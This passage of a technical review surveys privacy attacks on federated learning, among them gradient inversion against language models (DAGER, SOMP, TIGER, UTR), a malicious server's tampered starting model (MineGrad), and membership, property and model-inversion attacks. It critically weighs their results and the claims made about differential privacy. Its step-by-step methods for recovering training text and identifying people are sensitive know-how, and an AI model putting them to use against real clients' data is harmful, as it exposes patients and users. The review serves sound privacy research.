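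The final stage resembles the peeling attack on images, except that the server recalculates the contributions of all chosen sentences after each pick. Removing this stage reduced the scores more than removing any other part.

Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-J-6B, a decoder with six billion parameters, using film reviews of at most 512 tokens:

| Batch size | DAGER, ROUGE-1 | SOMP, ROUGE-1 | DAGER, ROUGE-2 | SOMP, ROUGE-2 |
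|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

DAGER recovered single reviews almost perfectly, so its difficulty came from the mixing of several long texts in one gradient, not from length alone. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 with both GPT-J-6B and the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. However, their main results table lists the ROUGE-2 figures above as ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest shared sequence. The scores for larger batches appear only as ROUGE-L, so it is unclear what they measure.

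### TIGER: rounded and noisy gradients

DAGER's threshold makes it fragile. A real token has a distance of zero only if the gradient is exact, and a small error can push it over the threshold. Kalikman and colleagues therefore replace the test with a search. TIGER starts from a random embedding, runs it through the first blocks of the model, and adjusts it to reduce

$$\ell = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \left\| z^l - z^l P^l \right\|^2$$

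Here $z^l$ is the token's vector at block $l$, scaled to length one, and $P^l$ projects it onto the space spanned by that block's gradient. The server tries 500 random starts, keeps the best result, and picks the nearest token in the vocabulary. Using 15 blocks lets the server combine weak evidence from each. Unlike most gradient matching, this search needs no labels, but the server must know the batch size and the length of each text.

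The main tests used Gemma-3-4B, a decoder with four billion parameters, and 16-token sequences from Wikipedia articles. The table gives ROUGE-1 after the addition of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every gradient entry:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | DAGER, batch of 1 | TIGER, batch of 1 | DAGER, batch of 8 | TIGER, batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
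| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Rounding the gradients to BF16, a 16-bit number format, also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 for a batch of four. Ordinary low-precision training is therefore not a reliable defence.

Kalikman and colleagues call their noisy setting "DP-defended", but they added noise without the clipping and accounting that a differential privacy guarantee requires, so their results don't show that TIGER defeats differential privacy. In their fine-tuning trial, the model's accuracy hardly changed until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise they used against the attack. A client could probably have added more noise with little loss of accuracy.

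TIGER can also attack encoders, by adjusting all the tokens together. On EmbeddingGemma-300M without noise, it scored 90.8 on ROUGE-1 and 86.7 on ROUGE-L for one 16-token text. For one 256-token text, the scores were 64.5 and 26.5, so it recovered many of the words but lost most of their order. Even the weakest noise tested reduced ROUGE-1 for a 16-token text to 48.1.

### Why LoRA and adapters should leak less

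Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so clients often freeze the model and train only a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the client trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{in}} \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{out}}}$$

The rank $r$ is typically between 1 and 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trained values from about 16.8 million to 65,536. An adapter is a small network inserted into the model. It compresses each token's vector into a narrower "bottleneck", expands it again, and adds the result to the original vector.

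A client that trains only these parts sends far fewer numbers, which gives gradient matching less information. LoRA also weakens DAGER's test. The gradient of $A$ has only $r$ columns, so it spans at most $r$ dimensions. If a batch has more than $r$ tokens, the gradient reveals only part of the space they span, and the correct tokens generally no longer pass. At rank 4, the test is reliable only for up to four tokens. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) confirmed that DAGER performed much worse on 16-token texts when the rank was below 16.

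### Passive attacks on small updates

FedSpy-LLM, the attack by Meerza and colleagues, combines gradient matching with the subspace idea by penalising embeddings that leave the space spanned by the gradient. For LoRA and adapters, it adds a penalty on directions the gradient gives no information about. The server orders the recovered tokens by trying each remaining token in the next position and keeping the one whose gradient best matches the client's.

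The table gives ROUGE-1 for batches of four CoLA sentences. SLoRA and FedAdapter are versions of LoRA and adapters designed for federated learning.

| Model | All weights trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Small updates leaked less, but still leaked about half the words. On Llama-2, ROUGE-2 fell from 93.1 to 36.3 with SLoRA, so much of the word order was lost. The extra penalty makes the search prefer one of many possible answers, but it can't restore information that the gradient lacks. DAGER scored 48.7 on ROUGE-1 for Llama-2 with SLoRA, so the new attack's advantage there was modest.

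Larger batches and longer texts weakened FedSpy-LLM even when clients trained all the weights. On clinical notes with BERT, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 86.6 for a batch of one note to 50.9 for eight and 11.2 for 128.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* that their attack, UTR, recovers training text almost perfectly from adapter gradients. Their clients train one adapter directly after the embedding layer and others between the blocks. The compressing part of an adapter is a fully connected layer, so the server can divide each neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, as in the exact attacks on images, to get a mixture of token embeddings. The server tests which vocabulary tokens have embeddings in the space these mixtures span, then assembles those tokens into sentences. It uses grammar rules to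 discard unlikely sentences and the next adapter's gradient to check the rest.

At batch sizes up to eight, ROUGE-1 was above 99 on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, it was still 100 at a batch size of 128. But on GPT2-Large, it dropped from 100 at a batch size of 32 to zero at a batch size of 64 on two of the three datasets.

Chen and colleagues' analysis shows that the attack can't identify more distinct tokens than the bottleneck has dimensions. This seems to explain the drop better than GPT-2's one-directional attention, which they suggest as a possible cause but which Qwen also has. They made the bottleneck half as wide as the token vectors, which gives 640 dimensions for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. That is wide for a method meant to save parameters, and narrower adapters leaked less in their tests. The results also don't carry over directly to LoRA, which lacks the layer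 that UTR exploits.

### MineGrad: a poisoned starting model

A malicious server can get around the limit set by the rank. In the attack by Sami and colleagues, it gives clients a tampered pre-trained model before fine-tuning begins and also sets the starting values of the LoRA matrices:

1. It gives each position in the text a distinctive mark, a pair of very large numbers in the position encoding.
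2. It sets the frozen layers so that token vectors pass through almost unchanged.
3. It sets up the LoRA matrices so that the gradient of each column of $A$ is almost entirely a multiple of the token vector at one chosen position.
4. It divides that gradient by a known constant, subtracts the position encoding, and looks up the token.

The attack can recover up to $r$ tokens from each block of the model and can use different blocks to target different positions, so four blocks at rank 4 are enough for a 16-token text. On five datasets, ROUGE-L was a perfect 1.0 for BERT-base and both sizes of RoBERTa, a closely related encoder, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for BERT-large. Several blocks at rank 2 worked as well as one block at rank 16, so a low rank by itself doesn't protect clients from this attack.

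In larger batches, each gradient yields an average of the tokens that share a position, and the server has to search the vocabulary for a combination that matches that average. The server recovered at least 97.8% of tokens for batches of 8, but only 42% to 52% for batches of 64. Recovery also got worse for texts longer than 16 tokens when the server used the same rank and number of blocks.

Sami and colleagues did not try to keep the poisoned model useful. A client that monitored the model's accuracy might notice the problem, but the attack needs only one round, so the text could already have leaked.

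### Images from low-rank updates

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much like tokens, but an attacker has no fixed vocabulary of patches to test. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* studies ViT-Small fine-tuned with LoRA. An existing attack that used an image generator as its prior often put recovered patches in the wrong places, because the frozen position embeddings revealed too little about where they belonged.

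The paper's solution is for the server to add trainable position embeddings to the model's blocks, because their gradients show where the patches belong. For single CIFAR-10 images, this raised the average PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels, cutting the typical error from about 42 grey levels to 13. For 128-by-128-pixel faces, the average PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels. At rank 16, the lowest tested, the gain on CIFAR-10 was still 10.7 decibels. The vulnerability therefore comes largely from the server's choice of architecture, and these results don't show that an unmodified LoRA model leaks clear images.

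The advantage shrank in harder settings. With batches of four, images recovered from the modified model had a PSNR of 21.0 decibels, and the gain was smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32. When clients trained on 16 images over two to eight local steps, PSNR stayed between 13.1 and 13.6 decibels, an error of more than 50 grey levels. Those tests increased both the number of images and the number of steps, so they don't show which of the two protected the client.

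### Model size and local steps

A large model doesn't by itself protect its training text. The attacks on full gradients may even benefit from size, because larger models usually have longer token vectors, which leave room for more tokens before the gradient's space fills up. The evidence for LoRA is less complete, since MineGrad's results come from much smaller models:

| Attack | Server | What clients train | Models with billions of parameters | Smaller models |
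|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP | Passive | All weights | GPT-J-6B, Qwen3-8B | GPT-2 |
| TIGER | Passive | All weights | Gemma-3-4B | EmbeddingGemma-300M |
| FedSpy-LLM | Passive | All weights, LoRA or adapters | Llama-2 7B | BERT, GPT-2, T5 |
| UTR | Passive | Wide adapters | Qwen2.5-7B | BERT, GPT2-Large |
| MineGrad | Malicious | LoRA | None | BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, vision transformers |
| Attack on ViT-Small | Prescribes the architecture | LoRA and position embeddings | None | ViT-Small |

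All the scores here for models with billions of parameters come from single gradients, as in FedSGD. For FedAvg, Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. Clients used batches of four film-review excerpts and a learning rate of 0.0001. ROUGE-1 was about 95 after ten passes over the data and 95.7 after twenty, so the extra passes gave almost no protection. At a learning rate of 0.00001, ROUGE-1 was 99.8 after ten passes. A low learning rate keeps the weights close to their starting point, so the total change still resembles a multiple of one large gradient. Li and Li didn't test rates above 0.0001, where the weights would move further and the attack might work less well.

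## What can be learned from training without rebuilding records?

A server or another client can often learn private facts from training without rebuilding any record. It may discover that a particular patient's record is in the data, whose photographs a client holds, or which hospital treated someone. Some of these attacks need only the intermediate models, which every participating client receives. Three early studies from 2017 and 2018 showed what an ordinary client could learn this way.

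### Imitating another client's data

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, gave the attacking client a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes fake examples and a discriminator scores how real they look. The discriminator normally has to learn from real examples, but in federated learning the shared model can take its place because the victim has already trained it on real data.

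Suppose the victim holds handwritten 3s and the attacker has none. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It downloads the shared model and copies it to use as the discriminator.
2. It trains the generator to make images that the copy classifies as 3s.
3. It gives these images a false label and trains its local model on them.
4. It uploads the resulting update.

The false label makes the shared model misclassify real 3s. To correct this, the model has to learn finer details of a 3 from the victim's data, which the generator can then exploit. The generated digits were clearer with this interference than without it. In a test with 41 clients, each of the 40 honest ones held photographs of one person. The attacker started with no data and produced a close likeness of its victim's face.

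Hitaj and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that federated learning is "fundamentally broken". In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out that the generator produces a typical member of a class, which resembles the training records only if all members look alike, as images of one person's face or one digit do. When Melis and colleagues trained a GAN against a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face that gave no clue about which women were in the data. The interference also assumes that one client holds all the data for the class, and Melis and colleagues knew of no deployment where this is the case.

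### Properties unrelated to the task

Melis and colleagues tried to infer facts about clients' data that are unrelated to the model's task, such as whether people in the photographs used to train a gender classifier wear glasses. Their attacker is a client that follows the protocol. It subtracts one intermediate model from the next and removes its own contribution, which leaves the other clients' combined update. It also uses its own photographs to compute gradients for batches with and without glasses, and trains a small classifier to distinguish them. It then applies this classifier to the other clients' update.

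AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With two clients and a gender classifier, the attack recognised batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. For eyeglasses, the AUC was 0.94. The network's early layers had evidently learned to separate faces by many visible features, whether or not the task required them.

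The attack could also identify people. When half of a batch showed one person, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. For reviews, the AUC was above 0.95 for every author tested, even when that author had written only 30% of the batch. The attacker could also detect when someone first appeared in a client's photographs, which might reveal a new relationship or a recent trip.

Adding clients made the attack harder. In the image tests, AUC was still about 0.8 with 12 clients but declined as more were added. Some review authors could still be identified with 30 clients. Under FedAvg with three and five clients, Melis and colleagues tried to detect people who each appeared in 80% of one client's photographs, and succeeded for two but failed for two others. The results are therefore relevant to a small group of hospitals but are weak evidence about a round with thousands of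 phones.

A client also usually can't tell whose data has the property, because it sees only the combined update. Outside knowledge can help it work this out. For example, if a face first appears just after a new client joins, the photographs probably belong to that client.

### Signs that a model has trained on a record

Membership inference works because training fits a model to the records it uses. The simplest sign that a record was in the training data is a low loss on it. A related sign is a small gradient norm, the length of the gradient that the record produces, because training pushes this gradient towards zero for members. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, found that on shopping records the norm fell during training for members but not for non-members.

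A server that sees individual updates can also measure the angle between a record's gradient and a client's update. Suppose a batch contains $B$ records whose gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The update is their average, so its cosine with the gradient of any one member is

$$\cos(g_x, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{B}}$$

For a batch of 100, this cosine is 0.1, compared with 0 for a non-member whose gradient is perpendicular to all the others. In a model with millions of weights, chance alone rarely produces a cosine of 0.1. However, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* that gradients become nearly perpendicular in image models late in training but remain highly correlated in language models.

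*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, separates attacks that use a single update from those that follow a trend over many rounds. In *United We Defend* (2026), Bai, Liu and colleagues show one such trend, in which the gap in average loss between members and non-members widened considerably after about 60 rounds. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the server classified 57.4% of records correctly when it observed five epochs (passes over the data) among the first 25, and 85.1% when it observed five between the 100th and the 300th. Nasr and colleagues suggest that early training teaches general features, while later training fits unusual records. Membership inference can therefore improve as training continues, while gradient matching usually gets worse.

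Nasr and colleagues trained an attack network on the losses, gradients and outputs from several epochs. They also tested active attackers, who first change the model to raise its loss on a target record:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\,\nabla \ell(w; x)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the change. If a client holds the record, its next round of training sharply lowers the loss again; otherwise the loss stays high. A malicious server can also isolate a target client by withholding the other clients' contributions, so that the target's model fits its own records more closely.

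With four clients, these attacks classified the following shares of records correctly. The active server both raised the loss and isolated its target.

| Data and model | Passive server | Active server | Passive client | Active client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
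| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Half of the test records were members, so guessing would score 50%. The attacker had considerable help because it already knew half of the training records and trained the attack network on them. AlexNet also overfits badly on CIFAR-100. When trained without federation, it classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an attack can identify any members with few false alarms.

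As in the property tests, a client learned less when more clients took part. A passive client's attack accuracy on AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two clients to 67.2% with five.

Later work suggests that active attacks can be much stronger than this. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) tested several attacks on Texas100 under FedAvg, with similar data at every client. Passive inference was right 64.3% of the time, an attack that raises the loss 82.6%, and the paper's own poisoning attack 89.7%. Nasr and colleagues got different results with the same basic method, which shows how much the set-up matters.

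### FedMIA: other clients as a comparison group

Some records have a low loss on any model, so a low loss doesn't prove that the target model trained on a record. The attacker needs to know what the record's loss would be if the target had not trained on it. Attackers can estimate this by training shadow models, which imitate the target, on similar data, but this takes a lot of compute for large models.

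FedMIA (2025) instead compares the target client's update with the other clients' updates. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that only the target could hold the record, so the other updates serve as examples of non-membership. According to Bai and colleagues, the server compares losses or gradient cosines in a one-sided likelihood-ratio test. For example, suppose the cosine between a record's gradient and the other clients' updates averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A cosine of 0.06 with the target's update is then six standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence of membership.

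The comparison is less reliable if two hospitals hold the same patient's record, or if the target's data are of a different kind from everyone else's. It also requires individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In a federation of two hospitals, the target can be compared with only one other hospital.

Deng and colleagues, who developed a rival attack, tested FedMIA on language models with 30 clients. Its AUC was between 0.61 and 0.75 on BERT-Base, but between 0.49 and 0.56 on the much larger Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which is close to guessing. These tests provide little evidence about how FedMIA performs on image models.

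### Which client held the record?

In source inference, an attacker who knows that a record is in the training data tries to determine which client holds it. *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a COVID-19 diagnosis model. After learning through membership inference that a patient's record was in the study, an attacker could use source inference to identify the hospital, which could expose its patients to discrimination.

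Under FedAvg, a passive server can test a record on each model that the clients return. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) shows that the best possible inference from these models about which client the record came from depends on their losses on it. If three hospitals' models have losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the second hospital is the most likely source. An ordinary client can't make this comparison, because it receives only the averaged model. That model may have a low loss on all three hospitals' records, since each hospital helped train it.

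### Was this person in the data?

An attacker often wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular person's data, rather than on an exact record. A patient may have records at several hospitals, for example, and the attacker may have only records that were not used in training. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied this problem with images of handwriting. They spread the images of 1,750 writers over 16 clients and left another 1,750 writers out. Writers averaged about 140 images each. Training used half of each included writer's images, and the attacker tested the model on the other half.

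One attack counts how many of a person's samples have a loss below a threshold, and the other counts the rounds in which the person's total loss fell. They performed about equally well, so the second attack's access to every intermediate model added little. The threshold attack correctly inferred membership for 82% of writers. To set the threshold, the attacker had to already know the membership of a few people, but five were enough for a good result.

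The attacks failed on dialogue from Shakespeare's plays, where each character counted as a person and the model predicted the next letter. Accuracy was 50% to 51%, because the model's losses were almost the same for characters whose lines were used in training and characters whose lines were not. Suri and colleagues suggest that the characters use letters in very similar ways. The risk therefore depends on how distinctive each person's data is for the task.

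They also trained the handwriting model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 4, changing only the unit that the guarantee protected:

| Protected unit | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person | 65% | 81.5% |
| One client | 51% | 41.0% |

The same epsilon can thus mean very different things, depending on whether it applies to each record or to each client. Record-level epsilon adds up over a person's records. For someone with 70 training images, an epsilon of 4 per image allows a total of up to 280, which gives that person no meaningful guarantee. Protecting whole clients stopped the attack but made the model nearly useless.

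### ProjRes: testing a record against one gradient

ProjRes, the attack by Deng and colleagues, checks whether a vector lies in the space that a gradient spans, as DAGER does. DAGER rebuilds a text by testing every token in the vocabulary, while ProjRes tests a text that the attacker already has. ProjRes doesn't need shadow models or a history of earlier rounds.

For a client that trains an adapter, a passive server proceeds as follows:

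1. It runs the candidate text $x$ through the model up to the adapter and records the hidden embedding $f(x)$, the vector that represents the text at that point.
2. It takes the gradient of the adapter's compressing layer from the client's update and computes the space $S$ that this gradient spans.
3. It projects the embedding onto $S$, which gives the closest point $\Pi_S f(x)$ in that space.
4. It subtracts this point from the embedding and adds up the absolute values of what remains:

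$$r = \|f(x) - \Pi_S f(x)\|_1$$

5. It labels the text a member if $r$ is below a threshold, typically 0.01.

Suppose the gradient spans the same plane as in the DAGER example, where the third number is the sum of the first two. A text with the embedding (2, 1, 3) lies in this plane, so its remainder is zero and the server labels it a member. For a text with the embedding (2, 1, 0), the closest point in the plane is (1, 0, 1). The remainder is (1, 1, −1), which gives $r = 3$, so the server labels it a non-member.

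Adding absolute values helps because embeddings of different texts are very similar. On BERT-Base, their cosine similarities were all above 0.91. Any one entry may differ only slightly, but hundreds of these differences add up to a clear gap.

With batches of 16 texts and adapters half as wide as the embeddings, ProjRes had the following AUC scores:

| Model | CoLA | SST | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
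| BERT-Base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.807 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.867 |

Deng and colleagues summarise this as nearly 100% accuracy in most scenarios, which is fair for the short sentences in CoLA and SST but not for the long film reviews in IMDB. The number of clients made no difference, since the attack uses only the target's update. The attack worked with a single adapter, wherever they placed it in BERT-Base.

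As with DAGER, the main limit is the number of tokens in the batch, here including any padding that makes the texts equally long. If embeddings have $n$ numbers and the trained layer has $m$ neurons, the attack is reliable only for up to

$$p_{\max} = \min(n - 1,\, m)$$

tokens. Deng and colleagues also report success against LoRA, but their LoRA module for the 14-billion-parameter model had 2,560 neurons. With a more typical rank of 8, their formula would allow only eight tokens, so the results don't show that ordinary LoRA updates reveal membership this way.

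On Qwen2.5-14B with SST, the AUC was 1.0 for batches of up to 64 sentences, whichever module the client trained. The results for very large batches are less dependable. For all five modules, the scores at batch size 384 are identical to those at 640, and the scores at 512 to those at 786, which suggests a copying error.

Each test used 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure the low false-positive rates that matter most. On BERT-Base with CoLA, the recommended threshold produced no false positives, but zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. All tests used FedSGD, so a positive result means the text was in that round's batch. The server must have the exact text, because a paraphrase doesn't count as a member.

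### Does ProjRes survive strong differential privacy?

Deng and colleagues state that ProjRes "remains effective even under strong differential privacy defenses". Their own results contradict this.

Differential privacy limits every membership test, however clever. Let TPR and FPR be an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the guarantee covers the record in question, its definition implies

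$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

The same inequality holds for the opposite answer, "non-member". Ignoring $\delta$, the two together give

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Under record-level differential privacy, an attack's AUC can be at most 0.73 when epsilon is 1 and 0.98 when epsilon is 4. A true AUC near 1 therefore rules out a strong guarantee for individual records.

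Deng and colleagues give no epsilon and don't say whether they meant to protect a record, a person or a client. They clipped the uploaded gradients at 1.0 and added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For BERT-Base on CoLA, the AUC scores and the accuracy of the resulting model were:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | AUC, batch of 1 | AUC, batch of 4 | AUC, batch of 16 | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
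| 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.996 | 0.863 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 51.0% |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.545 | 0.504 | 0.511 | 55.7% |

The attack worked well only with the weakest noise, except after one epoch of training, when it also worked at $\sigma = 0.1$ for tiny batches. The AUC in that case was 1.000 for batches of one text and 0.911 for two, but 0.537 for 16. At $\sigma = 1$ and above, the attack did no better than guessing at any stage.

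ProjRes succeeded only at noise levels where the privacy guarantee was practically meaningless, as a rough calculation shows. If clipping limits the length of the client's whole gradient to 1, the guarantee compares this gradient with an all-zero one, and $\delta$ is 0.00001, then epsilon for a single round is about 4.4 at $\sigma = 1$, about 90 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and over 5,000 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

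The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that none of the tested noise levels both stopped the attack and left a useful model. The model's accuracy fell from about 91% without noise to near chance at $\sigma = 0.1$.

Hitaj and colleagues made a similar claim for their GAN attack, with an epsilon of 10 or 100 for each shared parameter. They acknowledged that such values offer questionable protection. When they reduced epsilon to 0.01 per parameter, both the attack and the training failed. Their more lasting point is that a record-level guarantee limits what one photograph can reveal, while the generator learns what a person looks like from all of that person's photographs.

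Record-level guarantees don't prevent property inference, because it concerns many records at once. Melis and colleagues note that a client-level guarantee would limit all their attacks. But when they tried to train a gender classifier with such a guarantee, it failed to converge with any number of clients up to 30, and they expected useful accuracy only with thousands of clients.

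## What does the finished model reveal to its users?

A finished model usually predicts its training records better than new ones, and its users can exploit the difference. One cause is overfitting, where the model is much more accurate on the training data as a whole than on new data. Another is memorisation, where the model gives a particular record a far higher probability than chance would explain. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) point out in *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* that memorisation can begin before overfitting, so a model that performs well on new data can still leak. Some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy, according to work that Carlini and colleagues cite. If a dataset contains only one case of a rare disease, for example, the model has little else from which to learn about that disease.

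How much a user can learn also depends on whether they can only query the model or have its weights. Answers to queries often include a confidence score for each class. Someone with the weights can run the model privately and without limit, and can compute gradients. The weights add little to membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) explains that a record's loss is the strongest single sign of membership, and queries already reveal it. But having the weights can cut the time needed to rebuild a face from weeks to minutes.

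### Membership inference with shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that query access was enough to attack commercial services. The attacker uses the same service as the target to train several shadow models on data similar to the target model's training data. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, it collects the models' outputs on members and non-members and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies this classifier to the target model's outputs.

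The main tests used shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features, and the target model sorted shoppers by shopping style. Google's service trained the models in this table. Precision is the share of records labelled "member" that were in the training data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 2 styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
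| Shopping, 20 styles | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Census income | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

The attack worked best on models with many classes and a large gap between training and test accuracy. But overfitting wasn't the only factor. On the same shopping data, Amazon's default model had a larger gap than Google's, yet the attack's median precision was 74% against Amazon's model and 94% against Google's.

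The attacker didn't need real data either. It could start from a random record and keep changing features as long as the target's confidence rose, which took about 156 queries per synthetic record. With shadow models trained on these records, the attack still had a precision of 90%, but it found only about half of the members. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom and colleagues tested the much simpler attack that only checks for a low loss. Its accuracy came surprisingly close to that of Shokri and colleagues' method.

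### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, their likelihood-ratio attack, to allow for records that have a low loss on any model. It estimates how a model would treat a particular record with and without training on it:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them on datasets that include the record.
2. Query each one for its confidence $p$ in the record's correct label, and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve.
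3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
4. Query the target model and compare how well the two curves explain its answer:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

5. Label the record a member if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold.

Suppose the target is 98.2% confident, so $\phi$ is 4, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. For an unusual photograph, the curves might be centred on 4 with the photograph in the training data and on 1 without it. The target's answer is about 90 times as likely if the photograph was in the data as if it was not. For an ordinary photograph, the centres might be 4.2 and 4, so the same confidence is almost no evidence either way.

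With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier attacks in the comparison found 2.2% and 7.4%. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA found only 1.4%, barely more than the best earlier attack.

These figures depend heavily on how the owner trains the model. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack on models trained with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied image distortions, and on models that had first learned from a large public dataset. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

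| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy on new data | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, accuracy on new data | CIFAR-100, members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| The same, with pre-training | 97.0% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

The pre-trained models also had a different architecture, so pre-training may not account for all of the last improvement.

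A real attacker also has to set the threshold on its shadow models, because it can't test thresholds on the target's own training data, and members may be a small minority of the candidates. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold this way and assumed that 1% of candidates were members, an average of 67% of the records flagged on the better-regularised CIFAR-10 models were real members. This share varied widely between target models, and the attack flagged largely different records when they repeated the whole procedure with new random choices. One run would therefore be weak evidence about an individual, although a 67% chance of membership is still far above the initial 1%.

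### Membership in the data of language models

Training shadow models for large language models takes a lot of compute, so most attacks on these models do without them, and many do little better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether omitting shadow models explains these weak results. The researchers trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to one billion parameters, on web text and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models.

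When the models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, LiRA's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on model size. The attack was clearly better than guessing, but it wasn't a reliable test of membership. Repetition made it stronger, raising its AUC against a model with 140 million parameters from 0.57 after one pass over the data to 0.80 after ten.

The reassuring result for single-pass training therefore doesn't apply to every federation. A hospital that takes part in hundreds of rounds trains on the same notes repeatedly, and its dataset is far smaller than the millions of texts in these experiments.

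### Rebuilding a face from a name

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that the model strongly associates with a given class. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied it to face recognition models that were each trained to recognise 40 people. Given a person's name, the attacker starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises the model's confidence in that name. This resembles gradient matching, except that the attacker has no client's gradient to match and instead tries to maximise a confidence score.

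Crowd workers then tried to pick the person out of five photographs, or say that the person wasn't there. They were right 75% of the time for the simplest of three models, compared with just under 20% for guessing. Images from the other two models were blurrier, and workers did worse with them.

An attacker with the weights could rebuild a face from the simplest model in 1.4 seconds and from a network with one hidden layer in about 21 minutes. An attacker with only query access had to estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time, which took about 20,000 queries per step because the images had about 10,300 pixels. This attack took about a minute on the simplest model, but Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days on the larger networks.

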